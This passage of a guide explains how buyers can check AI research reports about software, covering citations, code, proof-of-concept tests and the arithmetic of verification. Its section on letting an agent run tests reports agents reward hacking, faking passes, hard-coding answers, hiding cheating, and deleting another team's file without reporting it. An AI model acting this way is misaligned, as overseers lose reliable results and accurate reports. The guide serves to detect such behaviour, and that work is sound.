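If the code is public, the buyer or a programmer can search it for the function that is supposed to implement the feature. The function's name proves little, so the programmer has to read what it does and find which other parts of the program call it, as Ruflo's auditor did. The programmer should also read the tests to see whether they cause the event in question and check the outcome, or check only that the function returned something.

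Finally, the buyer can send the restated claim to the vendor and ask for a written answer: "Does this edition do this today, and on which page do you document it?" The word "today" makes it harder for the vendor to answer by describing a planned feature. A salesperson may rely on the same incorrect manual, but the buyer can ask the vendor to include the answer in the contract.

The table shows which false features each step can catch.

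| Step | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List the claims | Fabricated features that have no citation, by bringing them to the buyer's attention | Unimplemented and misdescribed features, which look like any other claim at this stage |
| Mark the decisive claims | None directly, but it shows where to spend the time | Any false feature that the buyer wrongly treats as minor |
| Restate each claim | Misdescribed features, if the version or plan turns out to be missing | Fabricated and unimplemented features |
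| Open the citation | Fabricated features with an invented or irrelevant source | Unimplemented features that the page describes |
| Find the current documentation | Fabricated features, and features misdescribed by version or plan | Unimplemented features that the manual presents as finished |
| Read release notes and open issues | Features that are only announced or that developers have removed, and stubs that users have reported | Unimplemented features that nobody has reported |
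| Search the code and its tests | Fabricated features, stubs, and functions that nothing calls | Features that fail only when the product runs, or that the vendor has switched off in its own service |
| Ask the vendor | Fabricated features, plan limits, and features still on the roadmap | Unimplemented features that the vendor believes are working |

### What to ask the agent for

The check goes faster if the report already contains the right details. A buyer could add this to the request:

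> For each feature, give the product version and price plan, and state whether the feature is released, in beta, announced or removed. Copy one supporting sentence from the maker's documentation and link to the page. If you cannot find such a sentence, write "not found".

The buyer can then search the linked page for the copied sentence, which takes a few seconds. This step is necessary because models can also invent quotations, and Rao and colleagues mention quoted text that did not appear on the cited page. If the sentence is missing, the page may instead have changed since the agent read it.

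An exact quotation helps expose fabricated features, and the product version and plan help with misdescribed ones. Neither helps much with unimplemented features, because the agent can accurately quote a manual that describes a feature the product doesn't have.

### A worked example

Haulbeck is an invented job-queue service, which keeps a list of tasks, or jobs, and hands them to programs called workers to run in the background. A company wants to use it to send invoices every night. The company's research agent recommends Haulbeck 4.2 on the $40 plan and credits it with five features, all of which the company considers decisive. Haulbeck's code is public, so the company can check each feature claim against the code as well as the citation and the documentation.

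| Claim in the report | Restated claim | What the company finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-runs jobs after a crash | If a worker crashes during a job, another worker starts the job again within five minutes, without help from staff | The cited page of the 4.2 manual describes this. The code has a function for it, but the only test involves no real crash. An open issue describes jobs stuck as "running" | Documented but unconfirmed |
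| Scheduled jobs | A job can start at the same local time every day, even after the clocks change | The manual and release notes agree, and the tests cover clock changes in both directions | Supported by documents and code |
| 90-day history | The $40 plan keeps records of finished jobs for 90 days | The price page lists 7 days for the $40 plan and 90 days for the $90 plan | Misdescribed feature |
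| Job limits | Staff can limit how many jobs run at once | The cited page is about a rival product, but Haulbeck's manual describes the limit and the tests cover it | Supported, but with a misattributed citation |
| European hosting | All job data stays on servers in the European Union | The cited link is dead and the manual does not cover the subject. The vendor confirms the claim in writing and offers to put it in the contract | Confirmed by the vendor only |

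The company can afford the $90 plan, so Haulbeck is still a candidate even though it costs more than twice the expected price. Two of the claims with bad citations turned out to be correct. The claim about crashes is still unverified, although its citation is accurate.

Crash recovery is hard to confirm from documents because a crashed worker can't report its own crash. The service has to detect that the worker has stopped responding. According to Haulbeck's manual, each worker sends a signal every 30 seconds, and a monitoring program returns the job to the queue after three missed signals.

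The function that returns the job looks complete, but its test begins by marking a worker as lost in the database. The test therefore shows that the function works once a worker is marked as lost, but not that the monitoring program marks it after a real crash. Readers also can't tell from the public code whether the vendor runs that program on its own servers. The stuck jobs in the open issue could come from a failure to mark crashed workers as lost or from one user's faulty setup. More reading is unlikely to settle the question.

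### AI systems that check claims

An AI checker can do some of this reading. Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval to check deep-research reports. It reads the whole report for context, then searches for relevant documents and summarizes them. Because a summary may omit the point that decides whether the claim is true, it then goes back to each document with detailed questions. It repeats this until it has enough evidence or has used up its budget.

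DeepFact-Eval correctly judged 83.4% of 621 claims from 15 research reports with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. Four older checkers, most of which compare claims with short search excerpts, scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. The test may favor DeepFact-Eval, because experts had used its verdicts when they revised the answer key. It agreed with 82% and 85% of the existing labels on two outside collections of claims.

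With GPT-4.1, checking a claim costs about $1.16, or $116 for a report with 100 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduces the total to about $21, but accuracy falls to 76.3%.

People also make many mistakes when checking claims. The researchers asked specialists with doctoral-level training to judge claims in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Most of the hidden claims contained planted errors, and a person who rejected every one would have scored above 80%, so the specialists evidently accepted many false claims.

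They then reviewed the verdicts and reasons of increasingly strong AI checkers over three rounds, and their own accuracy rose to 90.9%. No comparison group repeated the task without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same claims again.

The combination worked partly because the specialists and the AI made different mistakes. In one comparison, the specialists were initially wrong on 39.2% of the hidden claims and the AI on 27.3%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on

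$$0.392 \times 0.273 \approx 10.7\%$$

of the claims. The actual share was 11.2%, which is very close. But when both were wrong, the review never led the specialist to the right answer.

Two AI systems are more likely to make the same mistake, because they may read the same misleading page or may have learned the same false pattern, as Churilov's models apparently had when they invented the same package names. Huang and colleagues also had AI checkers review one another's verdicts, and concluded that the available evidence limited the results more than the reviewer's skill did. A second model that rereads Haulbeck's manual will therefore add little. It is more useful to give the second model only the restated claim and ask it to look for contrary evidence in the issue tracker and the code.

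### AI systems that compare documents with code

The evaluation of the READU system could not measure how many documentation errors it missed. Studies of scientific papers and their code provide a better estimate of what such a check misses. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real cases in which the code did not match the method described in the paper. The study gave 22 models the papers and the code and asked for a list of mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the 92 cases.

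The models were best at detecting steps that the paper described but the code lacked, which are the closest equivalent to an unimplemented feature. A stub may be harder to detect, because the code contains a function with the right name. The models also performed worse as the paper and code grew longer, and a commercial product may have far more code than a research project.

The mismatches the models reported were usually real. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the models' reports on 20 papers outside their original list, and confirmed 94% of the mismatches reported by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86% of those reported by GPT-5. An alert from such a checker is therefore worth investigating, but a lack of alerts is only weak evidence that the code is sound.

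The study also contains two signs of bias when a model evaluates its own work. The researchers suspect that their grader, GPT-OSS 20B, scored its own answers too high. GPT-5 also did unusually well at finding artificial mismatches it had written itself. It is safer for a buyer to use different models to write a report and to check it.

*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds more mismatches by dividing the work among several AI agents. Some look for each step of the paper in the code, while others look for each important step of the code in the paper. The agents then discuss apparent mismatches and discard those that come from reading too much into a vague sentence. On the same 92 cases, GPT-5.4 found 58.7% alone and 80.4% within this system, and about 94% of the system's alerts were correct.

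Even this system missed about one mismatch in five. SciCoQA also excludes ordinary bugs, so these scores don't measure how well a checker would notice a feature that developers built as described but fails in use.

### What a report leaves out

Checking the claims in a report cannot reveal what the report omits. Every statement about Timbrel could be true and well cited, while the report never mentions that the program lacks the access log the clinic has to keep. The agent may also have left out a better product.

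Omissions are difficult for AI checkers too. In the SciCoQA tests, models did worst on important steps that were in the code but missing from the paper, because no sentence in the paper pointed to those steps. Starting the search from the code improved results most on these cases.

A buyer can do something similar by listing their requirements before reading the report, then marking the ones it doesn't cover. Reading the product's known limits page and open issues in full also helps, because searching for the features in the report will not turn up restrictions the report omits.

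## Testing a feature with a proof of concept

The company considering Haulbeck has read the manual, the code and the open issues, and still doesn't know whether the service re-runs jobs after a crash. The company can find out by running Haulbeck and crashing some workers. This is a proof of concept, a small test that runs the product to see whether a feature works for the intended use.

### How a proof of concept differs from other trials

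The UK Cabinet Office's *Testing and Piloting Services* (2021) describes a proof of concept as a check of whether a product works in a test environment, and a pilot as the use of the buyer's preferred product in one area or group before the full rollout. The Australian Government's *AI transition stages and dimensions* makes a similar distinction, with made-up data for a proof of concept, and real users and live or nearly live data for a pilot.

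An acceptance test comes later, when the vendor has a system ready to hand over. According to IEEE's *Acceptance Testing*, it checks from the customer's point of view whether the system meets its specified requirements. If those requirements come from a contract, the software-testing body ISTQB (2018) calls this contractual acceptance testing.

In a vendor demonstration, the vendor usually operates the product and chooses what to show. Polega (2018), who co-founded a company that sells software to government agencies, admits in *Procurement* that demonstrations often become "flashy, highly rehearsed showcases" when the buyer gives little guidance.

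| Trial | Who usually runs it | Users and data | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor demonstration | The vendor | The vendor's own examples | What does the feature look like when all goes well? |
| Proof of concept | The buyer | Testers, with made-up data | Does the feature work for our purpose? |
| Pilot | The buyer and the vendor | A small group of real users, with real data | What goes wrong in daily use? |
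| Acceptance test | The buyer | The system the vendor is about to hand over | Does it meet the agreed requirements? |

The Western Australia Department of Treasury and Finance's *Proof-of-Concept in the Procurement Process Guideline* (2026) also applies "proof-of-concept" to a trial in a live environment, which the Cabinet Office would call a pilot. When a vendor offers "a proof of concept", the buyer should therefore ask whose data it will use and who will operate the product.

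### Preparing the test

A product can pass a badly designed test even though the feature doesn't work or won't be available to the buyer. Each step below prevents one kind of false pass.

The tester writes the pass condition before seeing any results. Otherwise, a tester who already likes Haulbeck may see 47 of 50 jobs recover and decide that is good enough. Western Australia's guideline has agencies decide in advance how they will measure success and what threshold they require. It also recommends specifying what a product must do instead of how its makers should design it.

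Next, the tester confirms that the package and the vendor are genuine. Otherwise, malware that an attacker published under an invented package name could pass by doing everything the test requires. Following the link to the package from the vendor's own website is safer than pasting an install command from the report. The tester should also compare the publisher's name in the registry with the one on the vendor's site.

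The test then needs an isolated environment, such as a spare computer or a new cloud account, with no real passwords or customer data in it. This mainly limits the damage if something goes wrong, but it also prevents a false pass. On a computer the company already uses, an old script might restart failed jobs every few minutes, and the tester would wrongly attribute the restarts to Haulbeck.

The tester also keeps the version and pricing plan fixed, because a free trial may unlock features that the buyer's plan lacks. The company tests version 4.2 of Haulbeck on the $90 plan it would buy, and turns off automatic updates to its own copy of the worker software. Microsoft's *Proof of concept or pilot* likewise advises companies that run pilots for customers to use properly licensed software and avoid trial environments.

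### Running the test

The buyer should choose the inputs, because a vendor's sample file may be the only one that works. A stub can contain a ready-made answer for that file. Some inputs should be awkward, such as an invoice with a total of zero or one for a customer with an accent in the name.

The most important step is to check what the feature actually did and ignore the success message. For example, the tester opens the exported file or looks for the synced appointment in the other calendar. A tester who trusts the message will pass a stub, because one line of code can print "completed" without doing the work.

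A negative control is a second run in which a pass should be impossible, usually because the tester has turned the feature off. If the control passes anyway, something other than the feature produced the result, so the first pass doesn't show that the feature works. Suppose a tester checks whether a backup program restores deleted files, and the files come back. If they also come back with the program turned off, a cloud drive on the same computer was probably restoring them.

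Washington State University's purchasing department built a similar check into its script for vendors of bidding software, *Software Demonstrations Strategic Sourcing Competition* (2017). The vendor first withdraws a sealed bid, changes it and resubmits it. Later, the vendor tries to change the bid after the deadline "and fails". This second step would catch a program that accepted every change.

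The tester should also deliberately cause a failure and test the feature under a realistic workload. A feature that works when one person tries it once on a good connection may still break when a program crashes, the network drops or 200 requests arrive together.

After the test, the tester records the date, version, plan, settings, inputs, pass condition and raw outputs, including those of failed runs. The Cabinet Office recommends a final report that compares the findings with the success criteria. Without a record of the plan tested, a colleague who reads "Haulbeck passed" months later may wrongly assume that the result also covers the $40 plan.

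Finally, the tester repeats the test after upgrades, because a feature that worked in one version may not work in the next. Vendors can change hosted services without announcing a new version, so tests of hosted features are also worth repeating on a schedule. Repeating a test takes little effort if the tester has saved it as a script.

### The job-queue test

Suppose Haulbeck's vendor hosts the queue, but Haulbeck runs the workers on its own computers and can crash one whenever it likes. Haulbeck sends about 200 invoices on an ordinary night, so it tests with 200 jobs and crashes a worker during 50 of them.

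The company writes down that the feature passes if, after each of the 50 crashes, another worker restarts the interrupted job within five minutes without help from staff, and all 50 jobs finish.

Each job handles one made-up invoice. The job first adds a "started" line, with the time and the worker's name, to a results table that the company keeps outside Haulbeck. It then waits a minute, calculates the total with tax and adds a "finished" line with that total. The company can later compare these totals with its own calculations.

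The test proceeds as follows:

1. A script picks 50 of the 200 job numbers at random.
2. It submits the 200 jobs over about an hour. Ten workers are running, so one is nearly always free. Otherwise a recovered job could miss the five-minute limit just by waiting its turn.
3. When one of the 50 jobs starts, the script waits between 5 and 50 seconds and then kills the worker. It does this only on the job's first attempt.
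4. The script confirms that the job has a "started" line and no "finished" line, which shows that the crash really interrupted it. It then starts a new worker to replace the dead one.
5. Fifteen minutes after the last crash, the company counts the "finished" lines and checks when each interrupted job started again.

The script has to kill the worker abruptly, as a power cut would. In an orderly shutdown, the worker can notify Haulbeck and hand back its job before it exits, so a queue that can't detect crashes could still pass the test.

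The test also has to run long enough. Haulbeck's monitoring program acts only after three missed signals, or about a minute and a half, so a tester who stopped waiting after one minute would wrongly fail a working queue.

For the control, the company changes Haulbeck's settings so that it tries each job only once, then repeats the whole test. The 150 undisturbed jobs should finish as before, and the 50 interrupted ones must stay unfinished. If they finish anyway, the test is faulty. The kill command may have closed the worker's window while the job carried on in the background, or the company's own script may be resubmitting failed jobs.

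The company's test can catch a stub that only replies "completed", much like the ones in Ruflo, because the stub leaves the results table empty and the script never finds a running job to interrupt. The same stub would easily pass a test that only submitted 200 jobs and counted the "completed" replies.

The table compares the two tests in four situations.

| Situation | "Completed" replies in the naive test | Jobs finished in the main run | Jobs finished with re-running off | Conclusion |
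|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haulbeck re-runs interrupted jobs | 200 | 200 | 150 | Pass |
| A stub replies "completed" and runs nothing | 200 | 0 | 0 | Fail |
| Haulbeck runs jobs but never notices a crash | 200 | 150 | 150 | Fail |
| The kill command doesn't stop the job | 200 | 200 | 200 | The test is faulty |

All four situations produce the same result in the naive test. The main run reveals the stub and the queue that fails to detect crashes, but only the control can distinguish a working queue from a faulty test.

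The company should add two checks to its test. In one run, it should submit all 200 jobs at once, as its invoicing program will, and check that they finish by morning. It should also kill a few workers just after a job has produced its invoice but before the worker has reported back to Haulbeck. A queue that re-runs interrupted jobs will probably run these again, and the customer would get two invoices. The report's claim would still be true, but the company would have to make each job check first whether its invoice has already gone out.

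### What 50 successes say about the failure rate

If all 50 interrupted jobs finish, the true failure rate could still be above zero. Suppose Haulbeck loses a share p of interrupted jobs. The chance that 50 in a row survive is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself 50 times. Statisticians commonly take as the upper limit the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058 .$$

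The 95% upper limit is therefore about 6%. If Haulbeck lost more than 6% of interrupted jobs, a perfect result would occur less than once in 20 such tests. Dividing 3 by the number of trials is a quick approximation, and it also gives 6%.

Only the 50 interrupted jobs count toward the sample size, because the other 150 didn't need to be recovered. With no failures in 10 interrupted jobs, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 26%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 interrupted jobs with no failures.

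Whether 6% is low enough depends on how often workers crash. If crashes interrupt 20 jobs a year, the company would lose about one invoice a year and could probably catch it in its monthly accounts. The same rate might be far too high for a hospital that used the queue to send test results.

The formula assumes that the 50 crashes are separate events under similar conditions, so the script kills workers one at a time over an hour. If the company killed a single worker that was handling 50 jobs, it would test only one crash, and the 50 successes would be weak evidence about the next crash.

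If one of the 50 jobs is lost, the upper limit rises to about 9% and Haulbeck fails, because the pass condition required all 50. If the company finds that its own settings caused the loss, it can correct them and run the test again, but it should keep both runs in the record. Repeating a test until it passes and filing only the last run lowers the standard without disclosing it.

### What a pass does not show

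Passing this test doesn't show how Haulbeck would cope with 20,000 jobs. The Australian Government's guidance leaves high-volume tests to the pilot, and the Cabinet Office notes that some benefits appear only at the scale of full rollout. The test also covers only one kind of failure, crashed workers. The company did not crash the queue itself, cut the network or take down the monitoring program, and a customer of a hosted service usually can't do all of these things.

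Security needs a different kind of check, because a queue can recover every job and still let one customer read another's invoices. The recovery test does not check for this, and running it with made-up invoices in an isolated environment would not reveal the problem.

The company also doesn't learn whether the vendor will still offer the feature in three years, or how quickly it responds when jobs get stuck on a Sunday. Contract terms and other customers' experience are better evidence on these points. Passing the test also doesn't verify Haulbeck's other features. For example, the company still has only the vendor's written confirmation that Haulbeck will keep all data in the European Union.

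### When the vendor offers no trial

If the product's code is public, the buyer can run a private copy. For Haulbeck, this would show whether the code can detect a crash, but not whether the vendor has turned on the monitoring program in its hosted service. The buyer can also pay for one month of the right plan, which may cost less than several meetings with a salesperson.

Otherwise, the buyer can take control of the demonstration. The company could send Haulbeck's vendor a script an hour beforehand, supply its own job names during the call, and choose when the vendor kills a worker. It would then ask for the same demonstration with re-running turned off. This prevents most of the rehearsing Polega describes, although the buyer still can't see what happens on the vendor's servers.

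A supplier demonstration is enough for some purchases. Western Australia's guideline recommends one instead of a proof of concept for, as an example, a standard personnel system in an organization with 1,000 employees, all under one set of employment terms.

The Australian Digital Health Agency advises buyers to write down the main points of each demonstration and to follow up any questions the vendor left unanswered. Its advice also covers site visits. A customer who has used Haulbeck for a year can say whether jobs have ever stuck after a crash and may be willing to show the job history. The vendor usually suggests its happiest customers, so it helps to find a customer independently, perhaps through the issue tracker.

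The buyer can also run the test after signing. One arrangement in Western Australia's guideline is a contract for the full product that begins with a proof of concept and lets the buyer terminate when that phase ends. The company could add its pass condition for the 50 crashes to such a contract. If Haulbeck then failed, the company would have lost time but could still terminate the contract.

### Letting an AI agent run the test

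A coding agent can write the job script, start and kill the workers, and count the results, probably much faster than a person could. It also makes the test easy to repeat after every upgrade. But an agent may cheat, for example by resubmitting the lost jobs itself and reporting that all 50 recovered. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the work the check is supposed to measure.

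How often this happens depends heavily on the model. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gave each model ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the other models' rates, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

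Small differences between models' scores mean little because the uncertainty is large. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself. The scenarios were not product trials, so the figures can help in choosing an agent but can't be used to estimate how many product tests it would falsify.

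One of the scenarios also shows why the agent needs an isolated environment. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

The wording of the request can make cheating more or less likely. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. It is therefore risky to tell an agent to "get the crash test to pass". A request to "find out whether Haulbeck recovers these jobs, and report a failure if it doesn't" at least lets the agent complete the task when the product fails.

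Forbidding cheating also helps, but not reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on computer-security tasks. Stricter instructions, including a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under these instructions, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.

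A second agent is a weak safeguard if it can see what the first one did. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat themselves. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. If the company wants a second agent to repeat the test, that agent should start in a clean environment without the first agent's files or messages.

### What a person should inspect

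Asking the agent whether it cheated is not enough. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK's AI Security Institute tested tried to cheat at least some of the time on its cybersecurity evaluations, and that models often failed to admit it afterwards. The institute detected the cheating with an automated monitor that read all of each model's reasoning and actions, but it warns that the monitor may have missed some cases.

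Records made during the run are better evidence than the agent's summary. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, which evaluates AI agents, includes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent in the catalogue effectively erased the evidence from its logs. For the Haulbeck test, a person should open the following records.

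| Record | What it should contain | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's full list of commands | The agreed test, and every run of it | Edited tests, or failed runs that the agent left out of its report |
| Logs from the worker computers | 50 abrupt stops, with times | Crashes that never happened, or that came after the job had finished |
| The company's results table | For each interrupted job, two "started" lines from different workers and one "finished" line with the right total | Stubs, and results that no worker produced |
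| Haulbeck's own job history | A second attempt at each of the 50 jobs, and no job submitted twice | Lost jobs that the agent submitted again by hand |
| The same records for the control run | 50 jobs that started and never finished | A test that can't fail |

The times in these records should agree. If a job's second "started" line comes ten seconds after the crash, Haulbeck's monitoring program can't have caused the restart, because it would not yet have detected that the worker was gone. The person can choose ten of the interrupted jobs at random and trace each from its first start to its finish, without reading all 200 this closely.

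To make cheating harder, the agent should not be able to change or delete lines in the results table, or to see the correct totals. An agent that knows the totals could write them into the table without running any jobs. The US standards agency NIST found agents that solved evaluation tasks using information they were not supposed to have. Agents also write fixed answers into their code to pass its tests, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

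The company can also plant a shortcut to catch the agent cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) argues that both people and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating, so it plants shortcuts in its tasks that leave a clear trace when an agent takes them. The company could leave a command called "mark-finished" in the test folder that adds a "finished" line to the results table and secretly records each use. The company should discard any run in which the agent uses the command. An agent that doesn't use it may still have cheated in another way, so a person should repeat a few of the crashes by hand before the company relies on the result.

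## Deciding how much to check before acting

A long report may contain a hundred claims, and a buyer who checks them all may save no time by using it. Simple arithmetic can help buyers decide which checks are worth making. The probabilities and costs in the examples are illustrative, so buyers should substitute their own.

### When several claims must all be true

The recommendation of Haulbeck rested on five decisive claims. Suppose each is 90% likely to be true, and that the truth of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all five are true is

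$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59 .$$

A report that is right about nine features in ten has a 41% chance of being wrong about at least one of five features.

Errors in the same report are often related. An agent that opens the manual for the wrong edition may get several features wrong at once, and Zhan and colleagues found that early errors can set off later ones. If five claims are each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true can range from 50%, if no two errors occur together, to 90%, if all the errors occur together.

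For example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent read about the wrong edition and got all five claims wrong. Otherwise, each claim is independently about 94.7% likely to be true, so each is still 90% likely to be true overall. The probability that all five are true is then about 0.72, compared with 0.59 if errors were fully independent. But if the buyer finds one false claim, the chance that each other claim is false rises from 10% to about 53%. A buyer who finds an error should therefore look for its cause and recheck the other claims.

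AI checkers also make many of the same mistakes as one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

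independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, that is only 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree about, so some of these "errors" are debatable. But on another task, where the majority vote was right 88.7% of the time, the nine models were still equivalent to only about 2.5 independent votes. Stronger models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

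### What a spot check can show

Suppose a buyer checks 20 random claims from a long report and finds no errors. By the same calculation as for Haulbeck's 50 crashes, the 95% upper limit on the share of false claims is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14 .$$

Up to about 14% of the claims could therefore still be false. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons a similar warning about operations with no recorded complications.

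The 14% is an upper limit, so using it as the expected error rate would be a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that putting such limits into a cost calculation to be cautious can backfire. They recommend using everything one knows about the likely rate.

A random sample is also a poor way to check any particular claim. If a report has 100 claims and only the one about two-way sync is false, a sample of 20 has an 80% chance of missing it. The buyer should check every claim the decision depends on and sample the rest. The sample is still useful, because several errors in minor claims are a reason to distrust the whole report.

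Disagreement between AI checkers can help a buyer choose which minor claims to check. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, an expert reviewed 100 claims that an AI checker had accepted. Of the claims that a second AI judge disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of claims chosen at random. The comparison rests on only five errors, all of them wrong details (such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170) rather than inventions. In a product report, similar errors might concern prices, limits and version numbers.

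### What a passed test is worth

Passing a test raises the probability that a feature works, and raises it more if a broken feature would have been less likely to pass. Bayes' rule combines the test result with the prior, which is the buyer's estimate of that probability before the test.

Suppose a feature has an 85% prior probability of working, so that out of 2,000 such features, 1,700 work and 300 don't. Working features pass a test 95% of the time and otherwise fail for some incidental reason, such as a wrong setting. A vendor demonstration might also pass 30% of the features that don't work, while a controlled test with the buyer's own inputs and a negative control might pass only 5%.

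| Test | Working features that pass | Non-working features that pass | Chance that a feature that passed works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor demonstration | 1,615 | 90 | 1,615 / 1,705 ≈ 95% |
| Controlled test | 1,615 | 15 | 1,615 / 1,630 ≈ 99% |

As a formula, with a prior p, a pass rate s for working features and a pass rate f for non-working ones,

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f} .$$

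The chance that the feature is missing is 5.3% after a passed demonstration and 0.9% after a passed controlled test. The difference is larger if the buyer starts with more doubt. With a prior of 50%, a passed demonstration raises the probability that the feature exists to 76%, and a passed controlled test raises it to 95%.

Watching the same demonstration twice adds little, because a stub that passed once will probably pass again.

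Failing the controlled test isn't conclusive either. Of the 2,000 features, 85 working ones and 285 non-working ones would fail it, so a feature that fails still has a 23% chance of working. The buyer should look for a fault in the test before rejecting the product.

### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose adopting a product without the feature would cost $40,000, including the cost of switching to another. A test costs $800, and rejecting a product that does have the feature costs $2,000, perhaps because the next best product is more expensive. The test is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the product has the feature.

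If there is a 15% chance that the feature is missing, buying without a test has an expected cost of

$$0.15 \times \$40{,}000 = \$6{,}000 .$$

With the test, the buyer pays $800 and still has a small risk of each kind of mistake:

$$\$800 + 0.15 \times 0.05 \times \$40{,}000 + 0.85 \times 0.05 \times \$2{,}000 = \$1{,}185 .$$

Testing therefore saves about $4,800 on average. It pays whenever the chance that the feature is missing is above

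$$q^* = \frac{T + eR}{(1-e)A + eR} = \frac{900}{38{,}100} \approx 2.4\% ,$$

where T is the cost of the test, e its error rate, A the cost of a wrong adoption and R the cost of a wrong rejection.

This threshold also shows when to stop checking. If a feature passes a vendor demonstration, there is still a 5.3% chance that it is missing, so the controlled test is worth running. If it passes the controlled test, that chance is 0.9%, and another $800 test would cost more than it saves.

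The formula applies only if the buyer will act on the result. If the managers have already decided to sign, the $800 test won't change their decision.

Underestimating the risk is usually more expensive than overestimating it. A buyer who puts a 15% risk at 1% and skips the test loses about $4,800 on average. A buyer who puts a 1% risk at 15% runs an unnecessary test and loses about $520. Buyers can't use published error rates for research agents to tell which estimate is right, because those rates mostly count unsupported claims, not false ones.

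*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows how underestimating the error rate can lead to too little checking. In its experiment, an AI reviewer could check nine figures in each of 40 financial briefs written by another AI. Lijo had planted an error in 30% of the briefs. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of the briefs, and 22.5% of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat such track records as unverified made little difference, and 17.5% of briefs still went out with an error. Lijo tested only one AI model, so people may behave differently.

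### Matching the checks to the decision

The cost of a wrong adoption depends largely on how easily the buyer can reverse it. Only that cost changes in the table. The test still costs $800, a wrong rejection still costs $2,000, and the error rate is still 5%.

| Decision | Cost if wrong | Testing pays if the chance that the feature is missing is above | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying a free tool for an afternoon | $150 | Never | Confirm who publishes it, then try it without any sensitive data |
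| A monthly plan for one team | $5,000 | 19% | Open the citations and current documentation for the decisive claims, and treat the first month as a trial |
| A yearly plan that requires moving data | $40,000 | 2.4% | A full document check, then a proof of concept for decisive claims that documents can't settle |
| A multi-year contract for the whole company | $400,000 | 0.24% | A proof of concept for every decisive claim that the buyer can test, then a pilot and contract terms |

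For the multi-year contract, even the 0.9% risk that remains after a passed test is above the threshold, so a second test of a different kind is worth running.

A product's price is a poor guide to how much is at stake. A free tool with access to patient records can leak them, and a leak can't be undone, so the tool needs to be checked as carefully as an expensive contract.

Some claims will remain unchecked. In *Managing Verification Debt*, a commentary on scientific research, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue that an unverified idea does no harm until a later claim or decision relies on it, and that trying to verify everything would halt progress. They propose "decision gates", points at which researchers check the claims that the next step depends on. If a claim is still unverified, an accountable person must explicitly accept the risk. The commentary doesn't test this proposal, but a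 buyer can easily apply it by writing "European hosting: not tested, accepted by the head of finance" in the purchase file.

Contract terms can sometimes replace a test by reducing the cost of being wrong. The contract could name the feature, the edition and the pass condition, and let the buyer cancel with a refund if the feature fails. If this reduces the loss from $40,000 to $5,000, buying without testing has an expected cost of $750 at a 15% risk, while testing first costs about $920. But a refund of the fee doesn't cover the weeks staff spent moving data or the invoices that never went out, and it is worth little if the vendor goes bankrupt.

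Staged adoption is another way to reduce the loss. The clinic could move three of its thirty staff to Timbrel for a month and keep the old calendar running for everyone. If two-way sync doesn't work, those three will probably notice within days, and the clinic can easily go back to the old calendar.

This works less well for features that people rarely need. If crashes interrupt 20 jobs a year, a month's use of Haulbeck will include only one or two. Even if two interrupted jobs both recovered, the true failure rate could be as high as 78%. The company would learn far more by causing crashes deliberately.

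### Does checking cancel the time saved?

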